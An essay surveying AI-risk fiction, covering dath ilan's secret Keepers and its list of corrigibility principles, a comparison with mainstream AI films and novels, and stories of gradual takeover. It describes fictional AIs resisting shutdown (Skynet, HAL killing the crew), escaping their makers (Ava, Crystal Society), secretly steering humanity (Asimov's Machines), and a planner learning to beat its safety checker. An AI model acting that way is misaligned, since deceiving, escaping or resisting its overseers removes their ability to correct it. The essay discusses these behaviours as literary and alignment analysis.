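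The head Keeper then kills herself and destroys her brain, giving up any chance of revival, and the Representatives adopt the plan. One reader thought their decision contradicted the story's own reasoning that sensible people should ignore such a gesture, because rewarding it would leave only suicidal people in charge. Another replied that the Representatives trusted a Keeper's sanity so completely that they took her death as evidence of how bad things were.

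### Who does what

The Keepers decide which ideas are too dangerous to discuss. They had already done this for nuclear weapons, an idea that dath ilan's equivalent of Leo Szilard brought to them before she told the government. The Legislators make the rules. One of them must read each regulation aloud and take responsibility for it, and the regulation lapses if that Legislator retires and no successor will do the same. The secret project's researchers, working in what the story calls the Basement of the World, figure out how to build a safe AI.

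The Keepers influence everyday policy through *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay out if something happens, so the price is an estimate of its probability. For example, a contract might pay one coin if people later vote that a policy was a mistake. At a price of 0.1, the policy looks safe. If the Keepers buy until the price reaches 0.7, Civilization will probably drop the policy, and they don't have to say what they know. Keltham remembers them betting against a bigger push to teach ordinary children computer science, but he never learned why.

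The bets hide the Keepers' argument but reveal that they have one, so a curious person can tell where to look. One reader thought this defeated the purpose of the secrecy. Another replied that the Keepers hide the danger in order to prevent it, so if teaching computer science would bring it closer, stopping the teaching is worth revealing a little.

Schools teach much of the background theory without mentioning its use. Children learn the orthogonality thesis, supposedly as a point about hypothetical aliens. They also learn *Goodhart's curse*, which says that a strong search for high scores on a flawed measure tends to find the cases where the measure is most wrong. In the 2014 post, Yudkowsky's narrator recalls a surprising amount of publicity for the theory of self-modifying agents. He guesses that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the mathematics their AI developers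 were using. He also recalls that computing stalled about ten years before he left, and suspects that somebody intended this.

Dath ilan has also hidden its history, locking away old books and mothballing old cities for reasons most people don't know. Keltham begins to wonder why after he meets gods in another world and realizes he has never heard anyone speculate about superhuman agents, though plenty of people must have been capable of it. The hidden past helps the author too, because a dath ilani who has never read about a badly run society must work out how one functions, and the reader can follow the reasoning.

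Keltham says that about a hundred people a year die for good, and that prediction markets open to the Keepers put everyone else's chance of living again at 97 percent. Yudkowsky told a reader that this implies dath ilan has at least a 97 percent chance of solving alignment. That follows if reviving the frozen requires an aligned AI, but commenters pointed out that a careful civilization might never build an AI and still learn to revive people. If revival were certain with an aligned AI and 95 percent likely without any AI, then a 40 percent chance of solving alignment and a 60 percent chance of never building an AI would still give an overall figure of 97 percent (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.97).

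### A country run by Hell

*Project Lawful* is also known as *planecrash*, because Keltham dies in a plane crash. He wakes in Cheliax, a country in Golarion, the setting of the role-playing game *Pathfinder*. Its god is Asmodeus, who values tyranny and slavery, and most of its people go to Hell when they die. Nobody tells Keltham this, and the government assigns an army wizard named Carissa Sevar and a group of agents to get as much science out of him as they can before he finds out. Keltham wants to start an industrial revolution, and begins with lectures on logic.

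Yudkowsky writes Keltham, and lintamande writes Carissa and most of Golarion. Each post shows a picture of the character, whose expression changes with their mood, and some posts are only a picture. Yudkowsky announced the story on LessWrong in *ProjectLawful.com Eliezer's latest story past 1M words*, and it ended at about 1.8 million words. He recommended it to people who had found the hero of *Methods of Rationality* too cautious and his lectures too short. The story includes torture and sexual abuse, and he warned that it is not for children.

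The gods of Golarion play the part of superintelligences. They are far cleverer than people but can send them only brief, unclear messages, so a priest has to work out how a god's few words apply to a situation the god did not mention. This reverses the usual alignment problem, because humans are trying to let a superintelligence steer them. Aspexia Rugatonn, who leads the church of Asmodeus, spends much of her time annoyed at how badly her subordinates do this. She becomes emotional when one of them finally explains corrigibility as well as she could.

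The gods' bargains affect people who have no part in them. In one scene, Hell orders Cheliax's temples to stop forcing children who show fondness for each other to do evil. According to a note on Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash*, this was because Asmodeus had agreed with another god, Milani, to reduce the number of souls going to Hell.

Several gods could destroy Golarion, and its present state is a compromise that none of them dislikes enough to destroy it. They refuse to give in to extortion, since that would encourage more of it. But they will bargain with somebody who would prefer no world to the present one, and they have ways to check that the preference is sincere.

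Suppose Keltham values the present world at −10 because of Hell, a destroyed world at 0, and a world without Hell at 10. The gods value the same three at 10, 0 and 8. Keltham would rather destroy the world than leave it alone, so the gods do better by closing Hell. If he valued the present world at 5, he would lose by carrying out his threat, and they would refuse. Keltham eventually turns himself into a minor god, uses physics the gods don't know to build weapons that could end the world, and gets his deal.

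Nethys, the god of knowledge, wants Keltham to succeed, but he never removes an obstacle until Keltham has shown that he could overcome it alone. Nethys prefers the present world to no world, so if Keltham won only through Nethys's help, the other gods would treat the demand as extortion by him.

A reviewer who admired the story noted that its gods are tailored to make Yudkowsky's ideas about decisions and corrigibility matter. That limits what the bargain can teach about AI, because the gods can verify each other's preferences and nobody can yet do that reliably for a language model. Readers also doubted that the line between a threat and a fair demand is as clear as the plot requires. One imagined a silk merchant who meets three highwaymen in turn, each sincerely proposing an equal split, and is left with an eighth of his silk.

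### Principles for a limited machine

Dath ilan's researchers would rather wait than build an AI they don't fully understand. They fear losing even one percent of what the future could be worth. But they have worked out in advance how to build a cruder machine in an emergency, and the story includes their list of principles. A LessWrong post, *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reproduces it:

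| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unpersonhood | The machine has no conscious experience, because using it would otherwise be wrong |
| Taskishness | Its task has limits in space, time, knowledge and effort |
| Mild optimization | It seeks an adequate plan and stops once it has one |
| Bounded utilities and probabilities | No outcome counts as vastly better or worse than ordinary ones, and tiny probabilities don't drive its plans |
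| Low impact | It causes few side effects beyond those of any normal way to do the job |
| Myopia | It works in short stages and looks no further than the end of each |
| Separate questioners | Components outside the planner check its plans for danger |
| Conservatism | It prefers ordinary means to exotic ones |
| Conceptual legibility | It thinks in concepts its operators can read |
| Operator-looping | People do any crucial step that they can do themselves |
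| Whitelisting | Its boundaries specify what to include, so anything unmentioned stays out |
| Shutdownability | Operators can switch off the machine and whatever it builds |
| Behaviorism | It does not model other minds in detail |
| Distance from disaster | It holds no full copy of its operators' values, which a small fault could reverse |
| Domaining | It learns only what the task needs and keeps subjects apart |

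Mild optimization is the simplest defense against the accidents in Yudkowsky's earlier stories. If an enchanted broom maximizes the probability that a cauldron is full, it will keep pouring until the workshop floods. A mild optimizer would treat a 99.9 percent chance as no worse than 99.99 percent and stop.

The bounds are meant to keep very unlikely outcomes from dominating the machine's plans. If a machine assigns a one in a trillion chance to something a quadrillion times worse than an ordinary failure, the expected loss equals a thousand ordinary failures, so that possibility would dominate its plans. If its utilities can only run from 0 to 1, the same possibility changes the expected utility by at most a trillionth. The list also suggests one in a million as the smallest probability worth considering. If the machine still starts planning around something less likely, it should stop and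 report an error.

The questioners are separate from the planner because a planner that can learn from its safety checks may learn to beat them. Suppose a checker misses one bad plan in a hundred, independently each time. It will probably catch any single bad plan, but if the planner sees each verdict and tries again, the chance that at least one of 500 bad plans gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99 percent. Dath ilan's checker can look further ahead than the planner, and the planner never uses the checker's answers to improve a plan.

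Whitelisting corrects the mistake of the fool in "Failed Utopia #4-2", whose 107 precautions mostly listed things for the genie to avoid. But the list describes a safe machine more than it explains how to build one. According to the list itself, "low impact" is much easier to name than to define mathematically, since a machine told to minimize its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies anyway. In the list, dath ilan also finds it easy to build an AI that doesn't interfere with its own off switch. Earth's researchers don't find this easy, so the fiction assumes a solution to the problem.

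Unpersonhood may also be impossible. One reader argued that any mind that works like a brain probably has conscious experience. If so, dath ilan could not build a useful machine that lacked it. Others thought conscious experience depends on a particular kind of self-modeling, which careful designers could leave out.

Another principle on the list is "anapartistic reasoning", a general understanding of corrigibility that would let the machine invent any safeguards its makers had forgotten. Potham and Harms use the same term in their training examples. The researchers in dath ilan would not try to build this understanding in a hurry. Harms wants corrigibility to be an AI's only goal, whereas dath ilan prefers many partial defenses to one deep idea that people might get wrong.

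In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky challenged other people to write such a list. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano found it a useful occasion to think about corrigibility, but he doubted that the exercise itself was worth much and expected judgments of the lists to come down to taste. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* expands another researcher's answer, which keeps the story's premise of a limited AI for emergencies. One commenter wasn't interested in listing properties and looked for a simpler idea behind them. If an AI breaks your vase while cleaning, you will judge it favorably if it behaves well and tells you, or if it hides the damage so thoroughly that you never find out. You will rate the behaviors in between lower. The commenter therefore expected corrigibility to be a fairly sharp category among systems that score well, a distinction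 that a list of fifteen separate properties obscures.

### A standard for real institutions

Secular Solstice's *Dath Ilan*, a speech for the rationalist community's winter gathering, argues for taking the invented civilization seriously, using cars rather than AI as its example. Electric cars are easier to introduce if they drive themselves, because a shared fleet can save its long-range cars for long trips. Self-driving is much easier in closed tunnels, where nobody steps into the road. The tunnels need electric cars, because gasoline cars would fill them with fumes, so each change depends on the others.

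This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their behavior alone. Dath ilani children learn about these at nine and learn that breaking out of them together is a duty, so dath ilan built the tunnels as soon as batteries and computers were good enough. The speech ends with the claim that Earth could become dath ilan.

AI developers may be in a similar position if each would prefer a slower pace but none will slow down first. Dath ilan is useful here because it prompts readers to ask who hears first when a researcher finds something dangerous, which named person answers for a rule that fails, and whether anyone can stop a project without winning a public argument. One reader of *Project Lawful* said it had taught them what questions to ask when trying to fix a society, which they had never considered because they had lived in only one. Another said it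 had given them a better account of why honesty and trustworthiness are worth the trouble.

*Project Lawful* also warns against judging a society by competence alone. Cheliax is well run by the standards of its world. Its queen, Abrogail, is a torturer who is often exasperated by other people's incompetence, and its leaders indulge in tyranny only to the extent that it doesn't interfere with their work. The orthogonality thesis seems to apply to governments as well as machines, since an institution can be excellent at pursuing a goal that nobody should want.

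### Is it only a world of Yudkowskys?

Many readers objected to the secrecy. If the "smart people" are the top one percent of dath ilan, a fifth of them is two million people, all pretending to have retired. One reader said that a company that made faster computers would drive out its rivals, so the Keepers could stop progress only by getting everyone to agree, which would not be subtle. A defender replied that the average person on Earth has never heard of many world-changing ideas because they are discussed only on the fringes, and that if intellectuals better understood the reasons for silence, even the fringes would stop discussing them. This makes the silence easier to believe than the halt in chip progress, which every customer would notice.

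The plan also depends heavily on the Keepers. Keltham says that corrupted Keepers could steer Civilization wherever they liked, since people mostly drop whatever the Keepers bet against. Dath ilan does have good safeguards against a coup. Counting the rehearsals, it spends more on making sure the public could defeat the army than on the army itself. Voters can withdraw their support from a representative at once but must wait 60 days before giving it to someone new, so no charismatic leader can take over in a week. These safeguards protect much less against an honest mistake inside the secret project, because the public can't object to something it doesn't know about.

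Others felt that Yudkowsky had given himself the population he needed. One reader had liked dath ilan as a dream of how Earth might have turned out, and was sad to learn how clever its people were. Another compared dath ilan to a plan for the perfect revolution that starts with living on the Moon and finding a sentient computer. Fans answered that dath ilan reached its high average intelligence by paying intelligent and altruistic people to have more children over many generations, without forbidding anyone else to have them. The government chose not to pay Keltham, and he resents it.

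If IQ has the usual standard deviation of 15 points in both worlds, about 1.3 million dath ilani have an IQ of 188 or more, compared with fewer than twenty people on Earth. The bell curve is unreliable at such extremes, but the gap suggests that dath ilan's success may be weak evidence of what better institutions could do for us.

Some readers doubted that intelligence would help much. One argued that in drug approval, cleverer regulators would catch more errors but cleverer companies would hide them better, so patients might be no better off. Others thought that most such traps would disappear if the average citizen understood them. Yudkowsky's account doesn't settle this because it often doesn't explain how dath ilan solves or avoids its problems. When people questioned him about dath ilan on Facebook, he repeatedly answered that its people would have noticed a problem and fixed it, or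 never got into it. One reader said this felt like showing off, since the questions were about problems that remain hard on Earth.

The story's length puts off many people who might have liked its ideas. One reader, who was used to long books and had spent sixteen months on a podcast about *Worth the Candle*, gave up on *Project Lawful* after 200,000 words with about as much plot as he would expect in 25,000. The slow pace is partly due to the format, because authors who take turns can't easily go back and cut a scene. Admirers reply that the story teaches through its characters as well as its lectures, and that some people understood corrigibility from the priests of Asmodeus before they had read anything technical about it. *Insights from Dath Ilan* (Udell, 2022) collects the lessons for people who don't plan to read the rest.

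The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI are much more modest than the head Keeper's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Dath ilan slows computing before anyone has an advanced AI to sell, while Amodei is asking companies to restrain a business they already depend on. Dath ilan's plan also works only if outsiders see almost nothing of what AI developers are doing, but Amodei wants outsiders to see more.

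## How these stories break with mainstream science fiction

In dath ilan, people start preparing generations before anyone can build dangerous AI. In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), people organize against the defense computer Skynet only after it has started a nuclear war, and they still beat it. In stories from the AI risk community, people rarely get a chance to recover after an AI attacks.

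The table below compares the main works and describes the mind or group in each whose power threatens everyone else, which is sometimes an alien, a god or humanity.

| Work | What it wants | How it gains power | Can the weaker side still win? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | To keep people from harm, then obey them | Learns to rearrange matter | Only after centuries | Two people end the simulated world and are left on an empty Earth |
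| "Failed Utopia #4-2" | People's happiness | Improves itself in about three hours | They can kill the AI but not undo its work | The AI vanishes and the men stay on Mars |
| *Friendship is Optimal* | To satisfy human values through friendship and ponies | Persuades people to upload | No | The uploaded live happily and most alien species die |
| "That Alien Message" | Humanity wants to escape | Thinks 60 billion times faster than its keepers | Not once humanity has internet access | Humanity gets out |
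| "Three Worlds Collide" | The Superhappies want to end suffering | Already stronger when they arrive | Only by blowing up a star | Humanity accepts their offer, or cuts itself off |
| "On Fleshling Safety" | Humans want many things, but not to obey their creator | Use tools, divide labor and build an AI | Yes, through a device hidden long before | All life on Earth dies |
| *Crystal Society* | Each sibling has its own Purpose | Hide from the scientists and trade favors | Perhaps, if the scientists notice in time | The siblings escape and fight each other |
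| *Red Heart* | To let its principal correct it | Many small gains in a secret laboratory | Yes, if it really is corrigible | The developers think they have probably succeeded |
| *The Metropolitan Man* | Superman wants to help people | Arrives with his powers | Yes | Luthor kills him |
| *Worm* | Scion wants data, then amusement | Arrives with his powers | Yes, at enormous cost | People torment him until he stops defending himself |
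| *Project Lawful* | The gods want different things | They have it already | Yes, by bargaining | Keltham gets his deal |

Hardly any of these beings hate people. The god Asmodeus is the clearest exception, and Scion comes to enjoy destruction. The stories also have no long war against a machine, because by the time people understand what is happening, the machine usually has what it needs. In "That Alien Message", for example, the outsiders have only three days to notice anything.

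The machines seldom have a convenient weakness either, in keeping with the rules of rational fiction. The superhero stories follow this rule less strictly, since they inherit kryptonite and Scion's grief from a genre in which very powerful characters have to be beatable.

These stories differ most clearly from the films in that their endings follow from what the AI values. Readers could guess several of the endings from the values in the second column alone. For example, an AI that values only human satisfaction will be a disaster for most aliens.

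### The best-known machines

Skynet is closer to the community's ideas than its reputation suggests. In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators panic when it becomes self-aware and try to switch it off, and it attacks to save itself, which is an example of instrumental convergence. But where CelestAI would have befriended the operators, Skynet spends about thirty years fighting a ground war with tanks and skeletal robots, loses to human guerrillas and sends an assassin back in time as a last resort.

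The machines in *The Matrix* (1999) keep people asleep in a simulated world and use their bodies for energy. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off about 97 watts, all of which has to come from the food, so the machines would do better to burn the food. They also have a form of fusion, and no competent optimizer would keep billions of rebellious prisoners to supplement it. One of their agents tells a captive that he hates the simulation and cannot stand the smell. He also says that the first simulation had no suffering and that people's minds rejected it. Williams built a whole novel on a similar idea, which the film covers in a few lines.

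HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. When they discuss disconnecting HAL, it reads their lips and then kills everyone aboard except Dave Bowman. It tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. In *Writing against Classical Evil AI* (2024), the novelist Erika Swyler tells her interviewer, Chang-Eppig, that HAL isn't insane. She thinks many of science fiction's evil robots are following conflicting or impossible human commands.

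*Ex Machina* (2014) is closer still to these stories. Nathan, who runs a technology company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to test Ava, a robot. The real test is whether she can use Caleb to escape. She does, and leaves him locked in the building. There is no war, and her opponents are fairly clever. But the audience learns little about what she wants, apart from a wish to watch people at a busy intersection, so they can't work out what she will do next.

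*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) contrasts Skynet with the "subtler and more rational AIs" of *2001* and *Ex Machina*. It objects, as Yudkowsky has, that critics attack film plots instead of the serious arguments, which concern machines that are indifferent to people.

Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013) departs from the community's assumptions by showing AIs that become far more capable than people without taking anything from them. Theodore falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She later admits that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them, and then she and the other operating systems leave. A LessWrong reader would ask what computers they are running on and why they don't need more.

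Isaac Asimov's robot stories are perhaps the closest match to this fiction. They mostly work like puzzles, in which a robot behaves oddly and someone has to find out how the Three Laws produced the behavior. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on interactions you could not predict from the Laws alone.

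In the last of them, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines manage the world's economy. Small errors keep appearing, and some of the Machines' opponents lose influence as a result. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin realizes that the Machines are doing this deliberately. They now protect humanity as a whole, even if a few people suffer, and they hide what they are doing because knowing about it would hurt people's pride. Nobody can stop them, and Calvin is delighted. Asimov had imagined a quiet, competent and irreversible takeover that follows from a rule, and he differed from the later writers mainly in trusting that rule.

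### What is typical

*Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, cites a study of the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on IMDb. Of 108 AI robots in them, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those could interact at almost a human level. The community's machines are unusual by this measure, since Prime Intellect has no face except one it chooses to show and CelestAI's body is a cartoon. But the study looked only at robots, so it would not have counted an AI without a body.

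Osawa and colleagues studied a broader sample of 115 fictional AI systems, which they chose with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors. They scored each system on nine characteristics and found four main groups: humanlike characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. The rebellious android is therefore only one type among several, at least in a sample that experts picked for variety.

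Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted their themes into four pairs. Each hope has a matching fear:

- Immortality, and the loss of one's identity
- A life without work, and becoming redundant
- Getting whatever one desires, and people no longer needing each other
- Power over others, and the AI turning against us

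The community's stories fit easily into this scheme, so their themes are standard even where their treatment is unusual. Síofra worries about the first pair before she emigrates, and the AI that moves Stephen to Mars illustrates the third. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), Cave and other colleagues also found that stories about AI in the English-speaking West tend towards "utopian or dystopian extremes". *Friendship is Optimal* combines the two extremes.

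*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) has the largest count, covering 824 works. People approved of only 21.2 percent of the fictional machines' decisions. This suggests that fictional machines usually choose badly at the key moments of their plots, but it doesn't show whether they act out of malice.

Even the 21.2 percent figure is shaky. A language model compiled the list of works and supplied the plots from memory, and people voted on just 51 questions. The list includes 95 nonfiction books, one of them Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the paperclip maximizer counts as a science fiction character. Sermanet and colleagues admit that the model got Skynet's motive wrong. It described the nuclear strike as a logical way to preserve the planet, when Skynet was defending itself. A model trained on a great deal of writing about misaligned AI might well misstate other villains'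 motives in the same way.

None of these studies measures how often fictional machines hate people or how often humans win. The community's picture of mainstream AI fiction fits a few very famous films, but nobody has shown that it fits the genre as a whole.

### Writers who got there first

The claim that these stories break with mainstream science fiction is weakest for novels and short stories. In 1947, Jack Williamson wrote about humanoid robots that protect people so thoroughly that they take away their freedom, and several later authors anticipated other parts of the pattern.

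Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) is about a starship crew who meet swarms of tiny metal machines, the descendants of robots that aliens abandoned long ago. The machines have evolved the ability to wipe the memory of any animal or computer that disturbs them, but they never became intelligent. The crew have nobody to hate or negotiate with, and the survivors leave. In Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), American generals build a supercomputer to help them win wars. According to the article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, it stops cooperating because it considers war illogical. It lectures scientists on the limits of their species and then falls silent.

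Vernor Vinge popularized the idea of a technological singularity, a point after which minds greater than ours would make the future impossible to predict. In his novella *True Names* (1981), hackers fight a figure called the Mailman, who answers messages only after long delays. He turns out to be an abandoned government security program that somebody left running. It grew steadily as it did its job, and it needed the delays to pass for human. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers wake an ancient superintelligence in an archive, and it outthinks them while they believe their precautions are working.

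Greg Egan had explored much of the philosophy in *Friendship is Optimal* by 1994. In *Permutation City*, an uploaded man rewrites his own tastes at intervals, so that he spends years perfectly happy carving table legs. Like "That Alien Message", which also came out in 2008, Egan's "Crystal Nights" involves fast simulated minds that study their maker's world and escape his control.

Iain M. Banks is the most prominent mainstream writer to imagine superintelligent AI turning out well. In his Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, superintelligent Minds run a civilization where people can have nearly anything and may leave if they like. Reading someone's thoughts without permission is such a serious taboo that other Minds shun a ship that does it. The avatars in *Worth the Candle* follow much the same rule. But the hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for the Culture's enemies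 because he thinks a society run by machines is a dead end.

Even machine narrators have a precedent. Osawa and colleagues mention Barrington Bayley's *The Soul of the Robot*, in which a robot tells his own story. Swyler's recent novel *We Lived on the Horizon* varies the idea behind *Crystal Society*. Nix, an AI used to thinking in many places at once, has to live in a single humanlike body and is slowly cut off from the rest of itself. Swyler set out to write against the "classic" evil AI of Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". She also finds it hilarious that so many people advancing AI call themselves effective altruists, so her view of machines evidently didn't come from the community.

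Science fiction has often influenced the community. Prime Intellect obeys Asimov's laws, Klurl and Trapaucius come from Lem, and Yudkowsky took his standard for rationalist fiction from van Vogt. *Insidious Imaginaries*, by the artist and researcher Grba (2025), goes further and argues that the academic study of existential risk is itself full of science fiction tropes. Grba is hostile to the whole field, but he is right that it never broke completely with science fiction.

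Some of the tropes in these stories are old and not very good. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes a recurrent plot about men and feminized machines that runs from the nineteenth-century novel *Tomorrow's Eve* to *Her*. In *Tomorrow's Eve*, a scientist builds an ideal android woman to replace his friend's shallow wife. The AI in Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" gives Stephen much the same gift. Yudkowsky treats this as a catastrophe, but his story still relies on the trope of the beautiful artificial woman.

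The community's writers mostly added the practice of giving a machine a clear goal and making its actions follow from it. Lem deliberately makes Golem's motives incomprehensible to humans, and the Mailman's origin comes as a surprise near the end. Iceman states CelestAI's goal early and in simple words, so readers can check every later scene against it. This makes the machines less strange than Lem's, but it lets readers argue about whether a different goal would have turned out better.

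### A planet of companies

"A Disneyland Without Children" (2023), a short story by L Rudolf L, has no dominant mind, unlike most of the community's plots. Alice and Charlie have crossed interstellar space to look for help against the Blight, which has the same name as Vinge's ancient superintelligence. It is dimming the stars across a region 30 light-years wide and spreading at a third of the speed of light. They find a planet covered in grey factories, with no lights and no answer to their radio signals.

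The factories work perfectly. They make electric cars that go undriven to other buildings for recycling, and clothes that circulate between warehouses. On one assembly line, robot arms sew black eyes onto an endless row of purple plush toys. When the travelers tap a data cable, they find polite emails about furniture orders that one automated company is selling to another.

In one story, someone has left a video beside a skeleton in a cave by the sea. It opens with stone tools and pyramids, then quotes the Declaration of Independence and Martin Luther King, showing that the dead aliens are humans. The rest is mainly headlines. AI writes executives' emails, then replaces the executives. Largely automated companies earn 2.5 times the returns of the others. Protesters find that an AI company board has practically written national economic policy, and police cannot raid a company because their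 own automated force won't carry out the order. Companies defeat new regulations in court. People starve because farming companies move into industries that make better use of the land.

Automated companies can take over without anyone attacking anyone. Suppose ordinary companies earn 10 percent a year, automated ones earn 25 percent, and both reinvest everything. If the automated companies start with a tenth of the capital, they will have nine tenths after about 34 years and 99 percent after about 53. The ordinary companies' capital also grows more than 25-fold in those 34 years, so their owners feel rich. But the amount of farmland hasn't changed, and the automated companies can outbid them for it. The last man in the video has no food, although he says that on paper he is "rich beyond all imagination".

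This story has no machine that plans to take over, as CelestAI does, and no single programmer whose mistake explains the result. Each company maximizes some number on a spreadsheet. Destroying one company would only make room for its competitors, and the government that tries to regulate them depends on the growth they provide. L Rudolf L credits Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* as the main inspiration, and took the title from Bostrom, who imagined a society full of economic marvels with nobody to benefit from them.

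The story requires the companies to fail to a fairly exact degree, pursuing their targets badly enough to starve their customers but sensibly enough to keep making cupboards with instruction leaflets. The leaflets give readers something familiar, without which they might not recognize the end of the world. L Rudolf L agreed that this exact future was unlikely but thought similar failures were quite plausible.

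### Changing a little at a time

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher, published the collection *The Gentle Romance* in December 2025. He wrote in *Book Announcement* that its 22 stories are about people trying to hold on to their identities as technology changes them. *The Gentle Romance Book Review* describes one story about an AI that designs computer chips from proteins, and another narrated by a self-copying space probe as it colonizes a distant galaxy.

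The title story, which Ngo first published online as *The Gentle Romance* in January 2025, follows a lonely programmer who at first refuses to switch on the AI in his glasses. When he gives in, he argues with it about the future. He expects his descendants to be disgusted by people like him, but the AI predicts, "You'll look back and love your current self."

Each later step is small. He learns to read messages as abstract images, which is faster than reading text. He buys a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, which he comes to call his meta-self. It calls him an idiot, as he often calls himself, and this sounds so harsh coming from outside that he starts recording kinder messages. A brain scanner shows him how much shame he carries. He makes friends, meets Elena at his book club and asks her out after his meta-self prompts him.

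He then gets an implant that lets him remember what copies of parts of his mind have done. In time his brain becomes the slowest part of him, and he and Elena leave their bodies behind. Later they merge into one person, who raises three virtual children and joins a group mind. When the group has to decide whether to settle other stars, it splits up so each member can choose independently. Alone for the first time in decades, he thinks of the cynical young man with the glasses and loves him, as the AI said he would.

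He ends up somewhere similar to Equestria, but nobody pushes him there. Billions of people keep their bodies or remain individuals, and the story gives no sign that they suffer for it. The AIs never become a separate ruling power, because they gradually become parts of people. One reader asked how he keeps his job when the AIs understand customers so well, and what legal or technical arrangements keep the AIs from taking over. The story doesn't explain this and assumes that alignment has succeeded.

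Readers were divided over Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance*, almost as they were over *Friendship is Optimal*. Some found it inspiring, while others saw a lonely man who gradually hands over his judgment and then dies. A commenter at Asimov Press, which published the story, liked it until a happy ending seemed likely, arguing that literature needs tension. Ngo's story was partly inspired by *The Gentle Seduction*, a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, whose fiction Yudkowsky had praised for teaching rationality. One reader thought the two titles should be swapped, since Stiegler's machines help a woman out of love and Ngo's seem to seduce a couple into killing themselves.

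Ngo replied that he is a romantic and thinks minds can gain enormously from growing together if they are careful and skillful enough. Few people are, so in his story AI supplies most of the skill. This makes the AI's prediction hard to assess, because the man who finally confirms it has spent decades taking advice from systems like the one that made the prediction. He would approve just as sincerely if they had guided him badly.

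## Writing minds smarter than the author

The AI in Ngo's "The Gentle Romance" correctly predicts how a lonely man will feel about himself decades later. Ngo doesn't explain how it knew, and he hardly could have, since an author who could reliably make such predictions would be as good a judge of people as the AI. Every writer who puts a superintelligence in a story has this problem, which Vernor Vinge learned about from a rejection letter.

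The first story Vinge sold, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have boosted with a computer. The Alexandrian, a review site, traces much of his later work to the story's question of what happens when science produces a superhuman intellect. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. He did once try something similar, but John W. Campbell, the editor who had published "With Folded Hands", turned it down. Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, reproduces Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else."

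Vinge took this as advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise. He added an option Campbell had not mentioned, which was to make them senile. He also thought the problem went beyond fiction. A bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could, and Vinge expected people to be in the dog's position once greater minds existed.

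Writers in and around the AI risk community have used all these options. "Three Worlds Collide" leaves out superintelligent AI by establishing that nobody ever got it to work. Socrates and Yunna are still young when their stories begin, and Vinge's own Mailman is in disguise. Scion resembles the senile superhuman, because the partner who did the planning is dead and he has enormous power but no idea what to do with it. Williams and Iceman took a greater risk by writing dialogue for a fully grown superintelligence.

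### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky's version of Campbell's warning, which he calls Vinge's Law, is that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. *Vinge's Principle* applies the same idea to real agents. You can't predict exactly what an agent smarter than you will do, though you may be able to predict that it will achieve its goal.

The argument is easiest to follow in chess. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you can't predict all its moves.

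An author can predict some things about a mind smarter than their own, but not its every move. If you guess a grandmaster's next move correctly 60 percent of the time, which is generous, your chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is 0.6<sup>40</sup>, or about one in 750 million. But you can be almost certain that the grandmaster will beat you. An author writing a superintelligence is in much the same position. Instrumental convergence suggests that the machine will seek resources and protect itself, which is enough to outline the plot. The author still has to invent the particular moves, and can only use ones they can think of.

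*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen to show how an observer should treat a much stronger player. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, the observer should look at the board again to see what they missed. The supplement calls such a player *efficient* relative to the observer, meaning that he may make mistakes but the observer can't predict them. Very advanced aliens, for example, might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but they wouldn't forget that hydrogen is light and guess too low as a result.

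This gives writers a practical test: a superintelligent villain can fail, but not through a flaw that the audience spotted in the first act. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), an AI presented as brilliant plans to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it, and guards the city with robots that people can fight hand to hand. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o whether Ultron had better methods, and it suggested several, including an engineered virus.

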